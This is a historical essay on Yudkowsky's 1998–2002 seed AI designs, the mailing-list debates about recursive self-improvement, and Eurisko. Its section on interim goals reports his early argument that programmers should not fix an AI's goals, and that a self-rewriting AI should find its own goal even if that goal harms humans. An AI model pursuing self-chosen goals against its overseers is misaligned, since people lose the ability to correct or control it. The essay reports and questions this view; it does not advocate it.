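# How the Singularity Institute's design for general intelligence developed, 1998–2002

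## Who wrote the designs, what they were for, and the versions in order

Between 1998 and 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, wrote several versions of a design for a computer program that could think about any subject and improve its own code. The design's successive titles were "Coding a Transhuman AI", "General Intelligence and Seed AI" and "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". Over the same years Yudkowsky went from posting on mailing lists to working for a nonprofit he had helped to found, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The Institute first aimed to build an advanced AI, and later became known for its warnings about the technology.

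Yudkowsky was mostly self-educated, according to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and came to the subject through the Extropians. They were transhumanists, people who expected technology to take humans beyond the limits of their bodies and minds and welcomed this. Much of their discussion took place on an email list, where Yudkowsky was writing about AI by December 1996, at seventeen. He posted the first version of his design there on 7 September 1998, four days before his nineteenth birthday, according to the birth date in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

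Yudkowsky wanted the design to bring about the Singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) defines this as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. Other writers use the word more broadly, for accelerating technological change in general. His goal was more demanding than his definition, since it required at least one such mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. The catastrophe he had in mind was war fought with nanotechnology, machines built to the precision of single molecules. He thought AI had the best chance of arriving first, so he wrote as someone who intended to build it soon.

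*Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998) began as a draft reply to Max More, a leading Extropian, who had challenged the claim that an AI as intelligent as a human would lead to one more intelligent than any human. In announcing the work, Yudkowsky credited More with provoking it. He wrote that he had tried to write down every principle that would affect the course of such an AI, and had realised at about three in the morning that the answer needed its own page.

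### Seed AI

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for the kind of AI he proposed. It appeared in the announcement of September 1998, and he defined it fourteen months later in *Re: AI*, a reply to another list member who had mocked the idea. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture, the overall plan by which its parts fit together. It uses this ability to make itself more intelligent, and the more intelligent version then redesigns itself better than its predecessor could have. The cycle continues until the AI has got all it can out of the available hardware, or until it is intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology, which would presumably let it build better hardware.

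He accepted that an AI of this kind must be self-aware, but only in the sense of having a working model of itself. The definition did not include conscious experience.

*The Plan to Singularity* added the condition that a seed AI is "initially dumber than human". If that is right, human programmers only have to write something less capable than themselves that can take over the work. The plan then depends on whether each improvement makes the AI enough better at programming to find the next one. If the gains shrink at every step, the process stops, perhaps well below human level. The definition assumes that they do not shrink, and More challenged this kind of assumption.

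Yudkowsky's idea of what a seed AI includes grew over time. In *Re: AI: This is how we do it* (February 2002), he described it as the sum of a general AI, a self-improving AI and a "Friendly" AI, his word for one whose actions benefit people. He guessed that general intelligence would take 80 per cent of the effort and the other two 10 per cent each. The website LessWrong, which credits him with the term, defines a seed AI as one that rewrites itself without human intervention. His own 1999 definition lacks this condition, which fits badly with what he wrote soon afterwards. In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001), a long document on the goals of such an AI, he proposed that self-improvement should not run ahead of the programmers' guidance, and that a very young AI might save its state and stop if its progress suddenly accelerated.

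### Symbolic AI and neural networks

AI research already had two main traditions when Yudkowsky began, and he thought neither would produce a mind.

Classical AI, also called symbolic AI, represents knowledge as statements made of named tokens. A program might hold the statement that a canary is a bird and the rule that birds have wings, and derive from these that canaries have wings. Classical AI programs often solve problems by searching a tree of possibilities. In noughts and crosses, the first player has nine possible moves and the second has eight replies to each, which makes 72 positions after two moves. A computer can follow every branch to its end and play perfectly. Yudkowsky regarded Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, as a glorified search tree.

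Tokens are a problem because only the programmer knows what they mean. Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist working in this tradition, gave a good example in *EURISKO* (1983). He found six possible meanings for a program's statement that the size of ships is large, including that each ship is large, that there are many ships, and that the program's own entries on ships take up a lot of memory. A person who knows about ships can tell at once which is meant, but the program has only the word and the rules that mention it. Lenat's remedy was to give each meaning its own entry. Yudkowsky took the difficulty as a sign that the approach was wrong. He called such systems "crystalline" because so much meaning rests on each token that, as he put it, a single error can break the whole.

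A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number for its strength. People train the network by showing it examples and adjusting the numbers a little at a time until its outputs are right. What the network has learned is spread across all the numbers, so small damage does little harm. But nobody can read a fact or a rule directly from the network, as they can with a symbolic program.

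One heading in the 1998 draft was "Grounding (vs. symbols and stochastics)", where "stochastics" seems to have meant the neural-network side of the field. Yudkowsky modeled his approach on the work of David Marr, a scientist who had explained vision as a series of stages between the flat image on the eye and a model of solid objects. In a passage of the draft quoted in his later mailing-list message *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, Yudkowsky stressed that the intermediate stages extract increasingly abstract features in a definite order and take a lot of code. They are neither random nor made up of high-level statements. He wanted similar stages for programming, between the raw text of a program and an understanding of what the program is for.

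Yudkowsky also tried to explain how the field had gone wrong. He argued in *The Plan to Singularity* that its main ideas dated from the 1950s to the 1970s, when computers were weaker than the pocket calculators of 1999. Researchers with such machines naturally took up theories on which a few simple principles, plus either a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge, would be enough. This may well be true as history, but it doesn't show that the theories were wrong, since people can have a convenient reason to believe something that is also correct. He came closer to an argument against them in April 2002, when he distinguished generic methods from general ones in *Patterns and intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002). Search trees and neural networks are generic because they can be applied to any problem, but he held that they usually solve only a small fraction of the cases, which AI projects then mistake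 for the whole.

### Eurisko

The existing program Yudkowsky admired most was Eurisko, which came from the symbolic tradition. Lenat conceived it in 1976 and described it at length in 1983. It was meant to make discoveries, and in particular to discover better ways of making discoveries.

Eurisko worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb. One of Lenat's heuristics was to look for extreme examples of a recursively defined concept by taking the simplest case, from which the definition builds up the rest. The program ran in three nested loops. It chose a topic, such as games or number theory, and stayed with it for minutes to days of computing time. Within the topic, it chose tasks from a ranked list. For each task, it looked for heuristics that might help, ran them, and examined the results. The heuristics were themselves entries in the program's store of concepts, so one heuristic could work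 on another and produce a new one.

Lenat took several years to get this to work. His earlier program AM had found interesting concepts in mathematics by making small changes to code in the programming language LISP. He concluded that this succeeded because LISP and mathematics are closely related, so a small change to the code for one useful concept often gives the code for another. When he made the same kinds of changes to heuristics, the results were almost always useless or worse. He solved this with a new language that replaced each heuristic's single lump of LISP code with dozens of separate slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. A small change to one slot usually gave a new rule that at least made sense. Lenat reported results in eight areas, including the design of fleets for a war game, three-dimensional computer chips, elementary set theory and the discovery of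 heuristics itself.

Yudkowsky had been looking for details of Eurisko since he was about fourteen. In a December 1996 message, *Re: Creative AI Shortcut?*, Yudkowsky (1996) explained that Eurisko created ideas with heuristics and tracked which heuristics worked best, but he did not know how Lenat had coded them. He did not get Lenat's papers until December 1999, so he wrote the 1998 draft without having read how its nearest predecessor worked. In *EURISKO article obtained*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the list that Eurisko had held the record in seed AI since 1982.

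Yudkowsky ranked Eurisko so high because its heuristics could modify heuristics, including the ones doing the modifying, which is self-improvement of a kind, and because it had done things that no human had done, in fields as far apart as games and chip design. *The Plan to Singularity*, written two years after Deep Blue's victory, calls it the best existing example of a seed AI, or of any AI. By 2001, when he had the papers, Yudkowsky was more reserved. He now described Eurisko as the first attempt at a seed AI only "in a sense", with no general intelligence and with crystalline parts. He wrote that its heuristics had turned out to be arbitrary pieces of LISP code, which the program spliced and altered, throwing away the many results that crashed. That account leaves out the slots, to which Lenat gave much of the credit. Yudkowsky also noted that a piece of Eurisko had found a way to assign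 value to itself, a fault that matters for any program able to rate its own parts.

Lenat's paper contains a more serious difficulty for the idea of a seed AI. He had stored Eurisko's control code, which decides what the program does next, in a form the program could alter, because he hoped it would improve that code too. Every attempt ended in bugs. Lenat blamed the program's poor understanding of programming and of how learning works. A seed AI has to be able to improve its own control code. If Lenat was right, the program needed a real understanding of code, and Yudkowsky had set out to design a program with that understanding before he saw the paper.

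### The Institute and the versions

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky incorporated the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000. The Atkinses supplied the money, and the Institute told the tax authorities that its purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Before the incorporation, Yudkowsky had already made public two versions of the design that he wrote alone. Yudkowsky (2000) signed *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology. He was also the sole author of the later versions, so the "Institute's design" was his throughout.

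The sizes below are those of the web pages, in kilobytes.

| Version | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| "Coding a Transhuman AI", first version | 7 September 1998 | about 210K, roughly half complete |
| "Coding a Transhuman AI" 2.0a | 18 May 2000 | about 180K |
| "Coding a Transhuman AI" 2.2.0 | 7 September 2000 | not known |
| "General Intelligence and Seed AI" 2.3 | 2001 | not known |
| "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", draft | April 2002 | 382K |
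| "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", in print | 2007 | book chapter |

Yudkowsky posted a temporary first version for a discussion called the Singularity Colloquium, in case the finished page took another two weeks. He offered several joking alternative titles, including "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". In Vernor Vinge's science fiction, a Power is a mind vastly beyond the human. Twenty months later, Yudkowsky hurried out the rewrite for a Foresight Institute gathering. He announced that the theory of general intelligence had arrived, but called the published part only the beginning. His notice on Foresight's website described two subjects, how to build a general intelligence and the special problems of one that modifies itself.

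Version 2.2.0 came out six weeks after the Institute's founding, according to Timelines, which takes the date from the document's version history. The following winter, Yudkowsky began adding a section on how to give the AI good goals, and it grew longer than the rest of the document. On 18 May 2001 he split the document in two. The section on goals became *Creating Friendly AI*, which had reached 909K by mid-June. The theory of intelligence became "General Intelligence and Seed AI", which Yudkowsky listed as version 2.3. In August he was still setting out the first milestones for a working program. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted the parts to work separately, and then to work together to produce a single thought that the programmers had planned in advance.

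Yudkowsky announced the last version on 7 April 2002 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and related subjects, and two weeks later on the Extropians list. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave his position as research fellow of the Singularity Institute and described the paper as a chapter for a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, with the planned title *Real AI*. The book came out five years later as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

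## The 1998 draft: domain modules, a world-model and a program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky hurried out the first version for the Singularity Colloquium, a debate about the predictions of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge expected machines to surpass human intelligence by about 2030 and to transform the world very soon afterwards, perhaps in a month or two. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, edited the debate. According to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, it ended with two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians list, starting on 6 September 1998.

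Max More, one of the invited commentators, had no doubt that people would one day build human-level AI, but he doubted that anything much smarter would quickly follow. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, More (1998) argued that an AI that merely thought faster than a person would still have a person's limited imagination, and would have to wait for experimental results and work with slower minds. Many people dividing up a problem could also match one fast thinker. Human-level intelligence might be too little to produce something better, since people already have it and cognitive scientists had not yet made anyone smarter. More therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with big improvements possibly taking years, decades or even centuries.

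In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection in the debate, because it is a question about minds and so has an answer. He posted the essay on the evening of 7 September, an hour after the draft, and introduced it as a few conclusions from that longer work. The essay gives his argument about growth at length and condenses what he had written about goals. He explained other parts of the design in messages to the list, some of which quote the draft. According to Yudkowsky, the draft had grown to 343K by July 1999.

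### The parts of the mind

The basic component is the domain module, or "domdule", which gives the AI built-in competence in one very basic domain. Matt Gingell, a list member, took the modules to be stores of specialist knowledge around a central model of the world, and saw nothing new in that. Yudkowsky answered in September 1999 that they hold codelets (small pieces of program) and that their domains are such things as causality, similarity and reflexivity, the mind's thinking about itself. Cars and the French Revolution would not get modules. In July 1999 he had also mentioned modules for causal analysis, combinatorial design and program code, along with a "heuristic soup". He credited David Marr with inventing domain modules before him.

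The world-model is everything the AI represents about its world. It consists of the contents of all the modules and the links between them. Yudkowsky told Gingell that nobody could point to one place in the program and call it the world-model. To take an invented example, suppose the AI is examining a program that crashes whenever a list is empty. The code module represents the instruction that tries to read the first item, the causality module represents the empty list as the cause of the crash, and the similarity module connects this fault to one that the AI repaired last week. The AI's knowledge of the bug consists of these three descriptions and the fact that they concern the same thing.

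Most of the difficulty in this plan lies in connecting the modules. A module that deals only in code has to be able to use a description in terms of causes, and the draft relied on "interfaces" and "translators" for this. Gingell replied that there was a lot of hand-waving in those words. He advised Yudkowsky to run an experiment, because plenty of Gingell's own good ideas had failed once he made them precise enough to program. He said that if a small team could get no positive result in a year or so, it should probably reconsider the approach.

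Yudkowsky thought this way of working held the field back because AI researchers implemented one piece of one problem at a time, limited themselves to what a few people could finish in a year, and so never built a complete mind. He may have been right that a mind needs all its parts before it can think, but two modules and a translator between them would have been a small enough project, and would have tested the part of the design that Gingell doubted. Yudkowsky's own 2001 milestones began with getting the parts to work separately.

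RNUI stands for representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. They are successive levels of skill with any kind of material. A program represents the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16 when it stores the four numbers, and notices something about it when it registers that each number is twice the one before. Understanding might mean connecting the doubling to whatever produced it, such as a population of dividing cells. Inventing would be producing a new sequence to meet a requirement. (The example is not from the draft.)

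Yudkowsky used the distinction against Damien Sullivan, another participant in the debate. Sullivan held that the human brain is a general-purpose computer, so it can understand any process a computer can carry out, if necessary by working through it with pencil and paper. Yudkowsky replied in *Singularity Analysis* that working through the steps only represents the process. Someone who simulated all of another person's neurons by hand would probably never glimpse that person's thoughts. Understanding, he argued, also needs mental machinery specialised for the kind of thing being understood.

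The same distinction explains why self-improvement is hard. A program can easily represent its own source code by holding a copy of it, but programmers have to build the other three levels. In his answer to Gingell, Yudkowsky described the entire problem of seed AI as writing a program that can "represent, notice, understand and improve on" its own code and overall design in an open-ended way. Gingell had remarked that whoever managed this would already have solved the interesting part, and Yudkowsky agreed. This was a large concession, because the attraction of a seed AI was that people could write something simple and leave the hard work to it, whereas on this account they would have to do the hard work first.

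In a message about how much self-awareness an AI needs, Yudkowsky (1998) described an AI that would form its symbols from experience. A module would examine a set of experiences, find the quality they share, and extract it into a "symbol core". The AI's symbol for "large" would then contain something taken from large things. Yudkowsky hoped this would avoid tokens that only the programmer understands.

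This module has to examine what other modules have produced, so it already involves some thinking about thought. Yudkowsky thought learning required this too. A chess player who moves a rook and loses can blame the move or their way of choosing moves, but an AI that cannot consider its own choices can blame only the move. Reflexive reasoning, which the table of contents groups with self-awareness and will, is meant to let the AI consider those choices.

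The draft also covered adaptive code, which changes through use. Yudkowsky had in mind what he called pattern-catchers, such as neural networks and programs that evolve. In a passage he later quoted to the list, he wrote that such systems need a separate problem on which to measure their efficiency. Ideally, one would measure how efficiently they improve themselves, but he thought this led to circular logic. He believed that a seed AI avoided this difficulty, and critics soon pressed him on it.

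### The codic cortex and the AI Advantage

The module for program code had a special place in the design. Yudkowsky called it a codic cortex, by analogy with the visual cortex, which processes sight. He asked readers of *Singularity Analysis* to imagine learning geometry, or mentally rotating a solid object, without a visual cortex. People write programs under the same kind of handicap, because evolution gave them no sense for code, so they read one line at a time and consciously work out what it does. An AI with a codic cortex would perceive the code directly, both while writing it and while it ran. It would not need a programming language, just as people don't need theorems to see that a ball is round. Yudkowsky expected debugging to be incredibly easy for such an AI, if it made any errors at all.

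Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, explained that he meant the analogy with vision to be exact. The visual cortex picks out edges, then surfaces, then objects, and a codic cortex would likewise notice low-level features of code first and higher-level ones later. Readers easily mistook the idea for programming skill, but a codic cortex, like the visual cortex, would not make plans. The rest of the mind would decide what a program should do. Yudkowsky was already replacing domain modules with a layered design when he wrote this, and he kept the codic cortex in the new design.

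He used the term "AI Advantage" for the result of joining human-like conscious thought to fast, simple algorithms in one mind. His example combined Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue. In the looser combination, Kasparov wonders how he could get a queen to a certain square, pauses for a fraction of a second while the machine examines a million moves, and comes back with the answer. In the tighter one, Kasparov never calls on the machine. His perception of a position already incorporates data from a million possibilities, and he skips straight to the dozen most plausible positions five moves ahead.

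Yudkowsky concluded that an AI with all the human abilities would surpass humans, because it would also have the advantage. This put it "considerably on the other side of transhuman". This was his first answer to More, who had imagined a human-level AI as a person who thinks fast. Yudkowsky also thought that extra computing power could improve the quality of thinking by letting a mind perceive things in finer detail. He wrote that six billion people who know a trillion words have gained little if an AI that has heard a hundred words has worked out the concept of a letter.

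The answer depends on how well the two kinds of thinking combine. Chess suits the example unusually well because its rules are exact and a machine can check any line of play immediately. Programming is similar, since running code shows what it does. More was talking about cognitive science, which is much less like chess. An AI with a new theory of how to think would have to test it, and that may take slow experiments however fast the AI's algorithms are.

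### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky described a seed AI's growth using three quantities. Power is the computing capacity available to the AI. Intelligence is what the AI can do, especially with code. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power.

Power and efficiency together determine an AI's intelligence, and intelligence in turn affects efficiency, because a more intelligent AI is better at optimising its own code. Power stays fixed in the short term, even if the AI has the whole Internet to run on. A gain in intelligence therefore brings a gain in efficiency, which brings another gain in intelligence. The question is how large each gain is compared with the one before.

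He expressed this with the slope de/di, the efficiency (e) that the AI gains for each unit of intelligence (i). If the slope is close to zero, extra intelligence hardly improves the code and the AI has reached a bottleneck. At what he called the Transcend Point, each increment of intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce an equal or larger one. Strictly, the ratio of each gain in intelligence to the last is de/di multiplied by the intelligence that each unit of efficiency adds.

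The ratio of each gain to the one before determines whether the total has a limit. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from Yudkowsky. If the first gain is 1 and each later gain is 0.8 times the one before, the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 and never passes it. If each gain is 1.1 times the one before, the total grows without limit.

| Gains so far | Total at a ratio of 0.8 | Total at a ratio of 1 | Total at a ratio of 1.1 |
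|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 50 | 1,164 |

A real AI's ratio would not be constant, since improvements might come easily at some stages and almost stop at others. Yudkowsky predicted a "sharp snap upwards" after a bottleneck, which in effect means that the ratio stays below 1 for a long time and then jumps well above it. He also allowed that an increment smaller than the last might be enough to sustain the reaction. This is mathematically possible, because gains that shrink slowly enough, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, still add up without limit.

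Yudkowsky expected architecture to be the bottleneck in an AI's self-improvement. An AI that does not understand its own architecture can only make its existing parts run better, including the parts that do the optimising, and it eventually runs out of things to optimise. One that does understand it can design new abilities, or a better AI. His precedent was Eurisko, which most lacked the ability to program new domains for itself. He thought architecture was probably also the Transcend Point, so an AI that got past it would "go all the way", but he called his claim that no later bottleneck would follow "just a guess".

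Computing power affected the forecast as much as design did, and better programmers might get a slower take-off. Yudkowsky imagined one case in which clumsy programmers build an AI that needs a hundred times the power of a human brain to be barely conscious. If this AI later learns to use power as well as the brain does, its old intelligence takes up only 1 per cent of the machine, leaving 99 per cent for growth. In the opposite case, skilful programmers build an AI that reaches human ability on a tenth of a brain's power. It then has no spare capacity and may have no better tricks than its makers, so it could stay at human level for up to ten years.

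At a later stage, which he called the Singularity Point, the AI can invent better hardware, for instance through nanotechnology. Power is then no longer fixed and grows along with the other two quantities. He estimated that the snap would begin below human intelligence, pass it rapidly, and stop at a level high enough for such inventions.

### Would the gains keep coming?

Yudkowsky gave a stronger version of More's objection than More had. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that minds in general get stuck at that level. He wrote that human intelligence was therefore a reasonable guess for where AIs would stop too.

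Yudkowsky replied that human brains have never tried to improve themselves. Genes set up the process that wires the brain, and that process does not depend on the person's intelligence. Any bottleneck would be in the wiring process, and he thought it was probably the architectural one again. He also argued that brains stopped growing because extra neurons needed too much food to be worth having, so their size does not show what more neurons could do. The reply removes one reason for thinking that AIs would stop at human level, but it gives no reason for thinking that their gains would continue. Yudkowsky repeated several times that More could be right.

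In his comments on Vinge, Hanson had argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so further improvement gets harder. Schools, he noted, teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century and computers had made engineers far more effective, but neither trend had produced runaway progress. On 8 September Hanson added that human progress comes from a whole economy, mostly through many small improvements, and asked why an isolated AI should find "a very long stream" of easy big ones.

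Yudkowsky replied, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He rejected analogies with economies and schools because no self-enhancing mind had existed before. In a passage quoted in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Hanson 1998), he said that AI programs progress either easily or with great difficulty, and that the field's history was a few big wins among useless failures. Hanson answered that, if so, someone should be able to write the winning ideas on one short page that would make any reader who understood it nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. This was plainly not the case. Yudkowsky then cited new research suggesting that evolution does not proceed only by tiny mutations, which is an argument by analogy of the kind he had just ruled out.

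By the end of the month Hanson had restated his point. He imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10 per cent better. The AI tries ideas faster as it improves, but it starts with the most promising ones, so the remaining ideas are worse. Yudkowsky wrote that this was the kind of argument he had wanted to hear, and Hanson answered that he had made it in his first comment. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson treated improvement as a series of small, separate steps, as if the time the AI spent on each would matter on a human scale.

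The disagreement is about which of Hanson's two forces is stronger, and neither man could measure them. Yudkowsky relied on his confidence in the design. In a message of 18 September, printed in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he estimated that with a computer as powerful as the brain and the help of a Manhattan Project he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years. Hanson relied on comparisons that might not apply. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed that people on all sides write down explicit curves for the return on such investments, so that they could say which historical facts would count against them.

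### Better at what?

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, doubted that the improvement had a direction. On 11 September he asked what a series of machines, each designing a better one, would be getting better at. He argued that skill at designing the next machine could not be the only answer, because the series would then have no purpose outside itself. IQ tests might work at first, but the machines would soon outgrow them and have to set tests for minds more intelligent than their own. The machines might also do better as narrow engineering specialists than as general thinkers, and nobody had said how they would choose.

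Yudkowsky replied the next day that a seed AI redesigns itself one module at a time rather than designing a successor. Each module has obvious measures of performance, such as its speed, how deep it searches, or whether a new chess module can beat Deep Blue. The AI's overall ability is its skill at redesigning modules, which is ultimately judged by these same measures. He said the AI might well become an extreme specialist in programming for a while, but it could always go back.

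In July 1999 Emlyn O'Regan raised the same worry about circularity, and Yudkowsky answered with an example from Eurisko. Applying the heuristic "examine nearby cases" to "investigate extreme cases" yields "investigate cases close to extremes", a definite new rule that can succeed or fail on particular problems. The general aim of optimising oneself breaks up into many different subproblems, and he thought these would give enough variety even if the AI never worked on anything else.

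This answer works well for a module whose job is clear, but less well for new abilities, which Yudkowsky regarded as the ones that mattered. Finney had noticed that intelligent people not only solve problems quickly but also understand some things that others cannot, which no speed test measures. When he asked how anyone could evaluate abilities beyond their own understanding, Yudkowsky said that the intelligence would evaluate itself, just as Einstein had no need to consult a college dropout about his own intelligence. But an AI with a mistaken idea of good thinking could then approve changes that make it worse.

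Finney also suggested that intelligence might mostly consist of searching for solutions. If so, a tenfold increase in computing power would bring only a modest improvement, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of a problem. Yudkowsky hoped that quantum computers could handle such searches. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, had already warned in his comment on Vinge that even quantum computers provably cannot solve some problems efficiently.

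### Interim goals and the rejection of Asimov's laws

Finally, Finney worried that the machines' goals might drift along the way, so that one of them developed a hobby and made its successors pursue it. Yudkowsky's rule was "Hands Off The Goal System, at least at first". Once the AI had passed human intelligence, people would have to rely on it not to make such mistakes.

Yudkowsky also did not want people to set the AI's goals permanently. One section of the draft is headed "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", after the built-in laws that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's stories, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being. In *Singularity Analysis* he warned that giving an AI arbitrary goals was incredibly dangerous and must not be tried. He argued that such goals would not last, because an AI that rewrites itself goes through many architectures and re-examines its beliefs at each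 one. It would arrive again at any goal that follows from its other beliefs, but a goal that was there only because a programmer put it there would not come back if it disappeared at a single stage. He thought there was an 85 per cent chance that, at some level of intelligence, such goals are certain to lose.

The alternative was an interim goal system. The AI starts without knowing what is worth doing, or whether anything is. It acts on the hypothesis that some goal has real value, so it has a reason to become intelligent enough to identify that goal. If nothing has value, all choices are equally good, so that possibility does not affect its choices. For example, an AI that thought it 90 per cent likely that nothing has value would still investigate, because investigating would be worth something in the other 10 per cent of cases and would lose nothing of value in the rest. Eventually it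 would know the right goal and act on it.

Yudkowsky had no idea what the goal would be, and accepted that it might be bad for humans. He thought people's fate depended on whether the superintelligence needed atoms, whether it valued humans, and whether it would force them to become superintelligent too. If it needed atoms and did not value humans, he said, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and said the balance between them changed every month.

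The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the opposite view in the same set of comments. He thought that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that it would not then change its most fundamental values. He argued that anyone who expected a sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and choose some worthier purpose was assuming that it had a human psychology. In his view, a superintelligence could want only to turn the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one that did.

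Yudkowsky's argument about support depends on there being a correct goal for reasoning to discover, which he assumed when he treated moral questions as questions of truth. If there is no such goal, the argument fails, since every basic goal is then arbitrary in his sense and an AI has to have one anyway. There is also reason to side with Bostrom about stability, because an AI that judges each change to itself by its present goals will normally reject a change that removes them. Yudkowsky's argument still applies to an AI that loses a goal by accident while rewriting itself.

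### Brown's proposal for a tool

In December 1998 Billy Brown, a list member, suggested leaving the dangerous parts out. Brown (1998) agreed that no group of people could impose lasting constraints on a self-modifying system, so he asked why anyone should build one. He would have kept the draft's approach with three changes. The AI would get a single goal and stop once it was achieved. It would have no module for thinking about thought. It could write and modify other programs, but not itself while it was running. The result would be a powerful tool that people could have much sooner and use for everything from science to writing better AIs.

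Yudkowsky thought all three features were "too central to useful intelligence to be eliminated". Even an AI with one goal needs subgoals to break problems into parts, and it might come to pursue goals that nobody had listed as such. A ban on self-awareness conflicted with the need for modules to deal with one another. If module A can think about module B, and B about A, the system is already thinking about itself. He doubted that self-awareness would emerge spontaneously, but worried that programmers might code it without realising. Without self-improvement, he wrote, Eurisko "would collapse in a heap". People could install the AI's changes to its own code by hand, but he doubted that an AI without reflexivity could document them well enough for anyone to follow.

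He wanted a seed AI mainly "to beat the nanotechnologists", whose work he feared would end in catastrophe. He also said he would trust an AI over any human being, including himself.

Brown answered the next day with a staged plan. Programmers would begin with a module for writing code, at first with nothing above the noticing level and a field narrow enough to code by hand. They could sell it as a programming tool and use the money to fund real research. Functions at the level of understanding would take several more years. After that, people would decide on each improvement, tell the AI to write it, and add the code themselves. Brown admitted that this could not go on indefinitely, because someone would eventually make a sentient version by accident. He thought this approach might give everyone who had a copy about a decade with a weak form of the AI Advantage, and perhaps time to connect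 parts of the program to human minds. He preferred this future because it would not leave everyone's fate to one person.

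## The 1999–2000 plan to build it as open-source software

Within months of Brown's proposal, Yudkowsky was working on a plan that also began with a programming tool, but he meant it to end with the self-improving AI that Brown wanted to avoid. On 28 April 1999 he saw how a programming language he had been sketching might lead to a program that optimises its own code, and from there to the Singularity. He made the seed AI of the 1998 draft the last step and worked backwards to a first step that two programmers could start on.

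The result was *The Plan to Singularity*. According to Timelines, it was first mentioned on a mailing list in September 1999, under the title "Creating the Singularity". In *SITE*, the message announcing the finished document on New Year's Day, Yudkowsky (2000) summarized the plan as using open-source AI to start an AI industry, with a target date of 2010.

### Why open source, and why programming tools

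Yudkowsky thought that a mind was too complex for any one project to build with realistic funding. A team working alone would use up its resources writing and debugging a few simple algorithms and the tools it needed. Open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on, could overcome this limit, as volunteers had shown with the operating system Linux. He expected a good enough idea to attract more programmers to an open project, whereas in a closed one it would add work for the same few.

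Volunteers might come because AI was exciting, but he did not want to rely on that. He wanted companies to make money from the system, improve it and run it on their own computers. His model was the Web, where a few people designed the protocols and everyone else supplied the pages.

The first product would be a tool for programmers. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer, who has no codic cortex (a brain area specialized for code), to a blind painter. Promising to replace human experts had ruined many AI companies, but this AI would not have to replace them. By his figures, half of all capital spending in the United States went to information technology, so cheaper software would be worth a great deal. The work would also bring a seed AI closer, since an AI that understands its customers' programs has some of the skill it needs to understand its own.

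This was a clever choice of market, but customers might not have paid for development all the way to self-improvement. An AI that only notices things about code can still be useful for spotting common bugs. Self-improvement also requires the higher levels, understanding and inventing, and a company that wanted a better debugger had little reason to fund work on those.

Yudkowsky also wanted openness to protect the project from its own managers. He feared that the future Institute's board might lose its nerve when the AI was ready, or insist on Asimov's laws. If the code was public, the engineers could leave and continue elsewhere. He worried less about strangers using his ideas, because he thought that anyone bright enough to build the AI without his help was bright enough to make their own strategic decisions, which assumes that technical skill and good judgment go together.

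### Aicore and Flare

Aicore was the shared core of the AI. Its first version, Chrystalyn, would be mostly crystalline, with functions that people wrote by hand and could understand at a glance. Yudkowsky called the eventual seed AI Elisson, and compared Chrystalyn to a picture of Elisson's mind, which later versions would turn into a sculpture and then into a mind. Starting with a picture allowed shortcuts, since Chrystalyn could contain knowledge it had no way of learning and parts it could neither understand nor change.

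The core would come with domain modules for general matters such as causes, similarities and goals. A company would add a module for its own business. Yudkowsky's example was cash flow. The company's programmer would write a way of representing the data and a set of small functions, each detecting one simple kind of fact, perhaps that a payment is late. Each function would carry a standard label that the rest of the system could use to identify the kind of fact it finds. The core would then supply the planning and prediction. If it had learned to look for anomalies in another field, it could, with a little experience, look for them in cash flow too.

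The labels addressed Gingell's doubt about how modules would understand one another by leaving that work to people. Yudkowsky expected that, at first, two modules might work together only if the person who wrote one knew about the other. He hoped that modules written by strangers could still work together through the causality module, which both would know. He thought the cost of connecting modules would do much to shape the industry.

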